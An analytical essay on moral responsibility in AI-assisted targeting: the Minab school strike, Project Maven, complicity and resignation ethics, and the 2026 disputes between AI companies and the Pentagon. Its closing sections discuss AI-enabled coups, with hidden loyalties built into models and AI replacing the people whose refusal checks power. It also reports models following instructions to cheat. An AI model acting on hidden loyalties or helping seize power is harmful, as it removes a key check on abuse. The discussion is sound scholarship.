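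This account agrees with Bloomberg's more than the headline suggests, since both trace the disaster to an old human record. Neither supports the view of Küsters and Conradie, who thought it increasingly certain that Claude, a language model that Maven used, had identified the school as a target. The two accounts differ over the final days. If some staff relied on Maven to notice old intelligence, "humans, not AI" divides the blame poorly, because the humans failed partly by trusting software to do a job it wasn't doing.

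Palantir says it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake, Hindustan Times reports. If Palantir is right, and it may well be, some officers were relying on a check that the company had never promised to make. One of Bloomberg's sources says the company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

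Such tools might not have saved the school. In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI reported that it had shown current AI models real satellite images of the site and asked them to mark military targets. The Albanian article *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that one leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the school in 69 per cent of ordinary trials. 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному* notes that Vals tested commercial models, not the versions companies supply to armed forces. Looking for targets is also a different task from checking whether a known target has become a school. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that AI would have noticed what the analysts missed.

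A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, Hindustan Times reports. The finding covers a strike in Minab and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding concerns the country, so it does not establish whether any individual officer committed a crime.

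### Who could have acted on conscience

To act on conscience at work, people need to know what they are doing, hold a moral standard of their own, have the time and power to act differently, and feel that the act is theirs. If the officials Bloomberg cites are right, people at different stages of the process lacked different things on this list.

The reviewers presumably knew that a school is not a legitimate target, and Albergotti's experts say that the military would have taken the site off its list if anyone had identified it as a school. But the reviewers didn't know what they were attacking and had little time to find out. A soldier should refuse an order to bomb a school as "manifestly unlawful", but that legal test could not help these officers because their order concerned a naval base.

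The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not control the target list and may not have known that the site was on it. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer at the Dutch tax office, was in a better position because managers at least discussed her memo.

Staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence may not have seen checking as their own task. This failing comes closest to one of conscience, because they could have asked what the software did. For Aquinas, it would matter whether they had reason to ask. After years of using a tool that gathers everything on one screen, they might have come to believe that it also checked what it displayed, which would make their mistake easier to excuse.

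More senior people had a better chance to act. Whoever demanded that staff approve more than 1,000 targets within days could have worked out how little time this left for each, and whoever cut the team for preventing civilian harm could have asked who would do its work. They could not have known that the mistake would be at Minab, but they could have seen the danger without secret intelligence, and they had the power to slow the approvals or restore the team.

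Hudson wants a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The rule would not have helped the children at Minab, but it would give commanders a selfish reason to check their records before a war, since a mistake could halt their campaign.

### Maven's early years in Somalia

One disaster can't show whether targeting software makes such mistakes more common. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for evidence in Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. The study uses the records of Airwars, an organisation that has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, and compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

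| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, largely because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate.

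Maven may have caused neither change. The Intercept (2020) reports that President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that commanders could then attack anyone they considered a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States. Other agencies had less chance to vet an attack. Because the rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that it is nearly impossible to establish Maven's role.

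The study is more useful as a reply to the claim that the software made strikes safer. If it did, the effect was too small to show in these numbers, or something else outweighed it. Bot Mutiny also cites a claim in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers had first trained the models on drone footage from there.

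Officers in Somalia may also have lacked a clear standard. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a man who had seen how strikes worked in Afghanistan said that a strike there normally had to pass five checks, such as the absence of civilians. He said that strikes in Africa had to pass fewer checks, and that he never worked out what the rule in Somalia was.

Maven's part is clearer in a 2019 strike in Syria that Shabibi describes, also told in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. During the raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends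 died. The American military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but did not establish who was inside, and the commander had to make another decision during the raid with very little information.

### Whether software changes what commanders owe

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that commanders cannot hand their responsibility to software. The US Navy holds a captain responsible for her ship even if it causes a collision while she is asleep. Filler sees no difference between a commander who accepts an algorithm's recommendation without questioning it and one who orders fire on an unverified report. He warns that confidence scores and layers of procedure can serve as a "moral car wash", which lets leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence and that they aren't responsible for it. If nobody seems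 accountable for what an AI system did, he blames deliberate or negligent choices by the institution.

Filler does not want armies to avoid AI. He thinks a commander also does wrong if she chooses a less discriminating method to avoid personal guilt, when a tightly constrained system would probably have spared civilians. Software can record what officers saw and which options they rejected, and a court could use those records against them.

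The sleeping captain has what Hart called role responsibility. The navy can remove her as captain without believing that she personally did wrong. Filler's principle therefore ensures that somebody answers for Minab, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. It could even make one commander the moral crumple zone for officials in Washington who set the pace and cut the staff. Filler partly answers this by saying that the navy removes leaders for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. That standard ought to apply to those officials too.

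In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that systematic killing, in which an organisation treats people as items in a category and works through them, encourages the killers to place less value on those they kill and weakens the killers' moral agency. They argue that autonomous weapons would repeat these effects or make them worse. They think dispassion can remove the reluctance that sometimes stops a killing, as well as the hatred and panic that lead their opponents to recommend machines. The Israeli officer who found killing easier because the machine did it coldly is an example of what they fear, although Lavender only proposed targets.

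However, people also kill without restraint when little separates them from their victims, as Reserve Police Battalion 101 did at Józefów. A system can also protect people, and Minab needed more procedure, of the kind a team of ten might have carried out. Renic and Schwarz's worry applies best to a process in which nearly every step moves a target closer to a strike and hardly anyone has the job of removing one.

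Defenders of Maven can reply that better information makes it easier for officers to act on conscience. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology was critical to protecting civilians. The argument has some merit, because the reviewers at Minab mainly lacked knowledge. Software that showed them the analyst's 2019 note would have helped them more than instruction on their responsibilities.

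Commanders can use the time that software saves to review each target for longer or to attack more targets. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets. Küsters and Conradie argue that precision means little when the pace leaves people no time to catch mistakes, and they see no evidence so far that AI targeting has reduced civilian casualties. Even Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review".

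The rules on autonomous weapons give little help with this problem. In November 2026 states were deciding at the United Nations whether to negotiate a treaty, but Bot Mutiny reports that it would not cover systems like Maven, because the UN definition requires a single system both to select a target and to strike it. Many people had judged the target at Minab, so the Pentagon directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives little help either.

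### Moral injury after a strike

People who did not object at the time may still judge themselves afterwards. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, allowing or witnessing something one believes is wrong. Drone crews seem to be at risk of it despite their distance, because they may watch a person for a long time and then see the strike in detail. Filler argues that watching in this way often produces intimacy rather than detachment.

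Surveys of drone crews have mostly measured post-traumatic stress. In 2014 the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators in the US Air Force had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment. Post-traumatic stress is a poor measure of moral injury, since an operator can be deeply ashamed of a strike without having the nightmares and constant alertness of someone who nearly died.

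In a 2017 study, Blair Wisco and colleagues asked American combat veterans directly about moral injury. Of these veterans, 10.8 per cent reported wrongs they had committed themselves and 25.5 per cent reported wrongs by others. The study covered combat veterans in general, so its figures are only a rough guide to drone crews, who face no danger themselves but may see more of what their weapons do.

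Image analysts can suffer too, although they don't fire weapons. In *The Wounds of the Drone Warrior* (2018), the journalist Eyal Press described Christopher Aaron, a former intelligence analyst who studied drone footage. After leaving the work, Aaron became ill and dreamed that he had to sit in a chair and watch innocent people being killed.

Aaron's distress, like the letters of the Hiroshima airman Claude Eatherly, suggests that conscience can survive work that divides killing into many small tasks. The evidence is modest, because drone crews also blame long hours and changing shifts for much of their stress, and a person can feel guilty about a justified strike. Guilt felt after a strike also comes too late to save the people killed.

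Drone crews and analysts suffer partly because of what they see. Officers who approve targets from a list may not suffer in the same way. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name, or approved one of 1,000 sites for a cruise missile attack, may never see anything that troubles them. Commanders could change this by showing officers the results of the strikes they approved, including the mistakes. Some officers would find that very hard to bear, but they would also learn which records to distrust.

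## Complicity, resignation and refusal

An officer who learns what a strike did to a school may decide never to approve another target, and an engineer who wrote part of the software may decide to resign. Both will probably hear that somebody else will take over their work, so refusing or resigning won't protect anyone. Even if that is true, continuing may make them complicit, because they would still be contributing to a wrong that others do.

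### Small contributions to a large wrong

In February 1945 Allied bombers set fire to Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the airmen in *Complicity* (2000). So many planes took part that no single crew made much difference to the fire. If people answered only for the difference they made, each airman would answer for almost nothing. Kutz concludes that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it, however little difference their part makes.

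This fits an engineer who joins a project to find targets. It fits less well someone who improves a general language model that an army later buys, because she meant to help build the model and had no strike in mind. Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and the philosopher Robert Goodin don't require a shared aim. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they count a person as complicit if she contributes to a wrong and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. How much blame she deserves depends on:

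- how bad the wrong is;
- how freely and knowingly she contributed;
- how much her contribution mattered, for instance whether the wrong could have happened without it;
- whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

They multiply the first three together, so someone who knowingly contributes to a terrible wrong may still deserve little blame if her contribution hardly mattered. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame.

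Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled with other refugees to camps in Zaire, took control of the camps and lived off the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew later that year, while other sections stayed longer. A doctor who stayed was helping the killers, but she may have been right to stay if refugees would have died without her. An engineer who stays at a company to make its targeting software safer can make a similar argument, provided she can point to something she has made safer.

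### George and the laboratory

The argument that an engineer may stay because she is replaceable runs like this:

1. If I leave, someone else will do my work.
2. So leaving would change nothing for the people it harms.
3. I have to leave only if leaving would change something for them.
4. So I may stay.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case where the argument looks even stronger. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably push the research along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, should tell George to take the job.

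Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George has built his life around certain convictions. Williams argued that George loses his integrity if he must drop them whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation.

Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He worried that someone whose only reason for refusing is to keep his own hands clean cares more about his virtue than about the victims. Williams later answered that George may refuse because of what the weapons do to people, without thinking about his virtue at all, although refusing for that reason doesn't make those people any safer.

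Glover rejected the excuse that a person's share of a harm was tiny. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but the villagers go just as hungry.

Derek Parfit took up the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. This is a good reply to the third step of the replaceability argument when people act together. It helps less in George's case because, given enough willing chemists, the weapons would exist even if everyone now at the laboratory had refused.

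Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances. Suppose a company will drop a targeting contract if enough engineers resign, but nobody knows how many that is. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 500, each of the first 500 resignations has a 1 in 500 chance of being decisive. If the contract would cause 1,000 wrongful deaths, an engineer who resigns saves two lives on average. But she saves nobody if the company would never give in, or if a competitor would take over the contract.

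Replaceability can weaken one reason for leaving, the hope of preventing harm. On Kutz's view, George would still be responsible for his part in the laboratory's work. He might plan to take the job and slow the research down, but then he would have to deliberately do bad work for years and hide it from his colleagues.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from inside "voice". An engineer can combine the two in several ways. From the mildest to the most drastic, she can:

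1. object to her manager and keep working;
2. refuse a particular project but keep her job;
3. threaten to resign, alone or with others;
4. resign quietly;
5. resign and explain why in public.

Managers listen more carefully to a critic who might leave, but once she has left, she can't use that threat again. The people who care most are often the first to go, so the company loses those most likely to object next time.

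Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. Some officials in President Johnson's government argued against the Vietnam War in meetings. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could safely ignore. Such officials can always tell themselves that policy would be worse without them, as many German officials told themselves under the Nazis. An official can guard against this by deciding early what would make them leave and telling a friend.

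### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas joined a panel advising the American government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid him $1,000 a day. He had worked for the navy and didn't object to military research. But he soon resigned, and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter explaining why nobody could ever trust the software. He argued that its programmers couldn't know what an attack would look like, that nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and that a war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

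Some colleagues told Parnas that the money would pay for useful research even if the shield never worked. He thought that taking money for a promise he believed impossible to keep would mislead the public.

The panel carried on without Parnas and concluded that the software was feasible with a different design. Research under the programme's original name continued until 1993. The government could easily replace his labour, but it could no longer say that he thought the plan would work. His essays also gave critics an argument they could check. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that the software might fail catastrophically the first time it was needed, though it is impossible to measure how much of that doubt came from him. He lost his fee but kept his university post.

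### What the Maven protest changed

Google's staff first objected to the Pentagon's Project Maven after the engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it on an internal blog, according to the AI Now Institute. Thousands signed a petition and about a dozen resigned. In a supporting letter quoted by Fortune (2018), outsiders warned that such contracts signalled "a dangerous alliance" between technology companies and "one country's military".

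Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. One of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker, left in 2019, and Daily Maverick (2019) quotes a colleague who called her a victim of retaliation. Google dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, as News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports.

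The replaceability argument, that others would do the work if Google's engineers refused, proved right for Maven itself. Palantir and other companies did the work, and American officers used the resulting system in the 2026 war with Iran. But the protest kept Google out of such work for several years. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from Maven.

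### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, to allow any lawful use of its models. The company refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (Fortune, 2026). His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) stressed that the military already used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis.

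Staff at Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, urged their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", had over 450 signatures when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune. The signers addressed the replaceability argument. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood (quoted in Reece, 2026).

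OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. In early March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from military contracts. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, then resigned. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she thought that AI had an important role in national security but that surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

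On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The signers argued that if Google accepted such work, they could not learn how the military used their technology, or stop it. Within hours the press reported that Google had signed a classified agreement. In May, according to Fortune, staff seeking a union at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, demanded an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Such a right would let people refuse a project without giving up their jobs or their influence on colleagues.

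Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a senior Android security engineer, announced his resignation around the same time. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) quotes him as saying he is a pacifist and will not work for militaries engaged in offensive war. He agreed to work out his notice until the end of August, but immediately stopped any AI work that the agreement might cover.

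Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October. Mint reports that Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, argued that current models were "not robust enough" for classified military work and that Google had little ability to monitor their use. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, had used machine learning to help electricity grids route power. She says in HR NEWS' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that she could not keep presenting DeepMind's work as a benefit to humanity while the company was, in her view, "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. Israel denies committing genocide, and Google rejects the claim that its technology is harming civilians.

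On Lepora and Goodin's account, Liguori's complicity was slight because her research on electricity grids contributed very little to any military use. But she also lent the company her reputation, which she could withdraw by explaining why she left. She had spent her last year organising protests, and after Google signed, she took sick leave and holiday to stop working. She now thinks that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

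### Turner's attempt to stop the contract

Turner began his campaign over Google's cloud services for American immigration agencies, after federal officers shot two people dead in January. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people it could hardly replace were ready to leave. He came to think that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist, helped to lead its Gemini models and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also thought a large group would be fragile, because Google could offer some members bonuses to stay.

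If Turner is right, the replaceability argument is roughly true of most engineers and false of a few. The calculation with 500 possible resignations would then be misleading, because it counts every engineer equally. The few who are hard to replace would also have a stronger duty to object, though they often have the most to lose by leaving.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says he persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. He also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules and sent them to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. They never gave him a verdict, and Google signed the Pentagon deal a few weeks later. Turner infers that Dean did not threaten to resign, because he would expect such a threat to have secured at least some binding limits in the contract. That is a guess,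 since Dean could have threatened to resign in private without getting any.

Dean left Google in August. Fortune reports that several other prominent researchers left with him, at a time of missed deadlines and exhausted staff. Nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon. His departure is therefore poor evidence about either his conscience or Turner's theory, which concerned a threat made before Google signed.

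Turner thinks anyone who signed the 2018 pledge and stays has to explain publicly how staying is consistent with it, or admit they no longer hold to it. He did not take a job at another AI company. Although he tried hard to find the right person, he concludes that society can't rely on individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

### What Google agreed to

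Turner describes Google's classified AI agreement with the Pentagon as having no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that it permits "any lawful government purpose" without such exceptions. But Common Dreams reports that it does not allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance without human oversight.

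The disagreement stems from the contract's wording, as relayed in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Google and the Pentagon agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". However, Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Turner regards "should not" as non-binding, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that other critics do too. Outsiders would need the full contract to settle whether the wording is binding.

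Even a binding clause would leave open what "appropriate" oversight means. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name might satisfy the clause. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, says in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) that the United States has settled on a "man on the loop" because its adversaries' AI decides so quickly, and that a human still makes "the final hit of the button". Under the usual definitions, a system that waits for someone to press a button has a human in the loop, not on it, so the public could easily misunderstand what a promise of human oversight covers.

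Google told Reuters that providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. In a reply quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, the company said it reviews public contracts through a consistent process, gives staff dedicated channels for raising concerns, and forbids retaliation. Liguori disputes the last point, saying in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* that people are scared for their careers and feel watched.

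### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Chell admires the engineers' position but thinks their salaries make it possible. He also thinks holding back would be irresponsible while America's adversaries advance. His remark about salaries is unkind and has no bearing on whether the engineers are right, but it is partly true, since an engineer with savings can resign far more easily than a caseworker who pays rent.

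A better argument is that voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but they can't remove the board of an AI company. If a supplier can forbid lawful operations, unelected people share in military command. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Reuters reports that the Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but that it wants any lawful use to be allowed.

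Soldiers also need equipment that works. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the government's supply chain risk designations of Anthropic. The court thought it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused a task during an operation, and it read the relevant law as not requiring hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A judge in California had ruled against a separate designation in August, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Anthropic was still challenging the Washington ruling in November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

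These are good reasons for a company not to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. They are weaker reasons against stating limits before signing a contract, because the government can then buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors. The democratic argument is weaker still against an individual engineer, because a government that may decide to build a weapon still has no general right to her labour.

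Refusal looks more like a veto when every supplier joins in, and the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted every supplier to refuse two particular uses. Their best defence is that Congress could settle the matter but had not. Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" leaves the decision mainly to the officials who want to use the technology, and to their lawyers.

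### An officer's question and a reservists' letter

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major with 21 years of service, was training to launch nuclear missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force replied that he had no need to know, and Hering answered that he did, "because I am a human being". He was willing to launch if the order was lawful.

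The Air Force removed him from training, and a board discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He later drove long-distance trucks. His question led to no known change in the launch procedure. Crews check that an order is authentic, and the president alone still decides whether to give it.

The Air Force had a serious reason for its answer, since an enemy may be deterred only if it believes that crews will launch, and two officers in an underground bunker can't examine the president. But that makes Hering's question more important, because if he couldn't judge the president's sanity, he needed to know that somebody else would. Weber's official could obey with a good conscience only because he knew who would answer for the order.

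In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote to the prime minister and the army's leaders, refusing to take any further part in operations against Palestinians under military rule. They wrote that the unit collected private information about people with no connection to violence, which the army could use to pressure them into becoming informers. Most of the reservists had worked far from anyone they harmed, as do the analysts who prepare target lists.

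The army said it had no record of the alleged abuses and criticised the signers for going to the press. More than 200 others from the unit signed a letter condemning them, and the army dismissed the 43 from the reserves a few months later. It announced no change in its surveillance. The 43 had civilian careers, so they probably lost less than Hering did. They also told the public what a secret unit did in its name, which they would not have done by resigning one by one.

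### Refusal as a check on power

These refusals changed little, but some orders fail when enough people won't carry them out. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants would not work for him, officials at the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped the city. He gave up within days. Refusal had also helped him at first, because most of the army's leaders declined to defend the elected government.

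The more people an illegal order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If it needs the help of 20 people who decide independently, and each is 90 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is about 12 per cent (0.9^20). With three people it is about 73 per cent. But people copy one another, as the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 did at Józefów, so a large group is a less reliable check than it would be if its members decided independently.

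Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that automation will remove much of this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, they argue that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to seize power, and that sufficiently capable AI could do those jobs instead. They warn that leaders could commission systems that are openly loyal to them, insiders could secretly build loyalties into systems that others use, and a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. The paper recommends, among other things, designing military AI to refuse illegal orders and having independent auditors look for hidden loyalties.

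Their warning depends on machines that can replace most of an army or a ministry, and a government would still need people to maintain them. But automation can weaken the check without replacing everyone, since going from 20 people to three already makes a large difference. There is also little reason to expect current language models to refuse by default, since in Köbis's experiments they carried out instructions to cheat far more often than people did.

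Anthropic has tried to build refusal into its model, Claude. In January 2026 it published a constitution that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic notes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands". It wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Dennis Thompson used the same phrase for the difficulty of finding out who is to blame when many people contribute to an act. The two uses are compatible because each person involved can use the others' involvement as an excuse, but can also try to stop the act by refusing to take part.

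The comparison with soldiers is flawed because copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to judge an order the same way. If the model is 90 per cent likely to comply with a certain illegal order, the chance that all 20 copies comply may be close to 90 per cent. For 20 people who are each 90 per cent likely to comply but decide independently, the chance is 12 per cent. A single error in training, or one person who tampers with it, could remove every refusal. Using models from several developers would reduce this danger, provided the developers trained them differently.

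Someone also has to decide what counts as illegitimate, and here Anthropic did. Anyone who objects to a company limiting an elected government's use of weapons will object to this as well. The Pentagon could reasonably prefer and buy a model that never refuses. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution for Claude.

The replaceability argument is weakest during a coup. When an engineer leaves a weapons laboratory, her employer has months to find someone else. Kapp had no time to train new bank officials, so each official who refused could do him real damage. If software had been doing their work, he might not have needed them.
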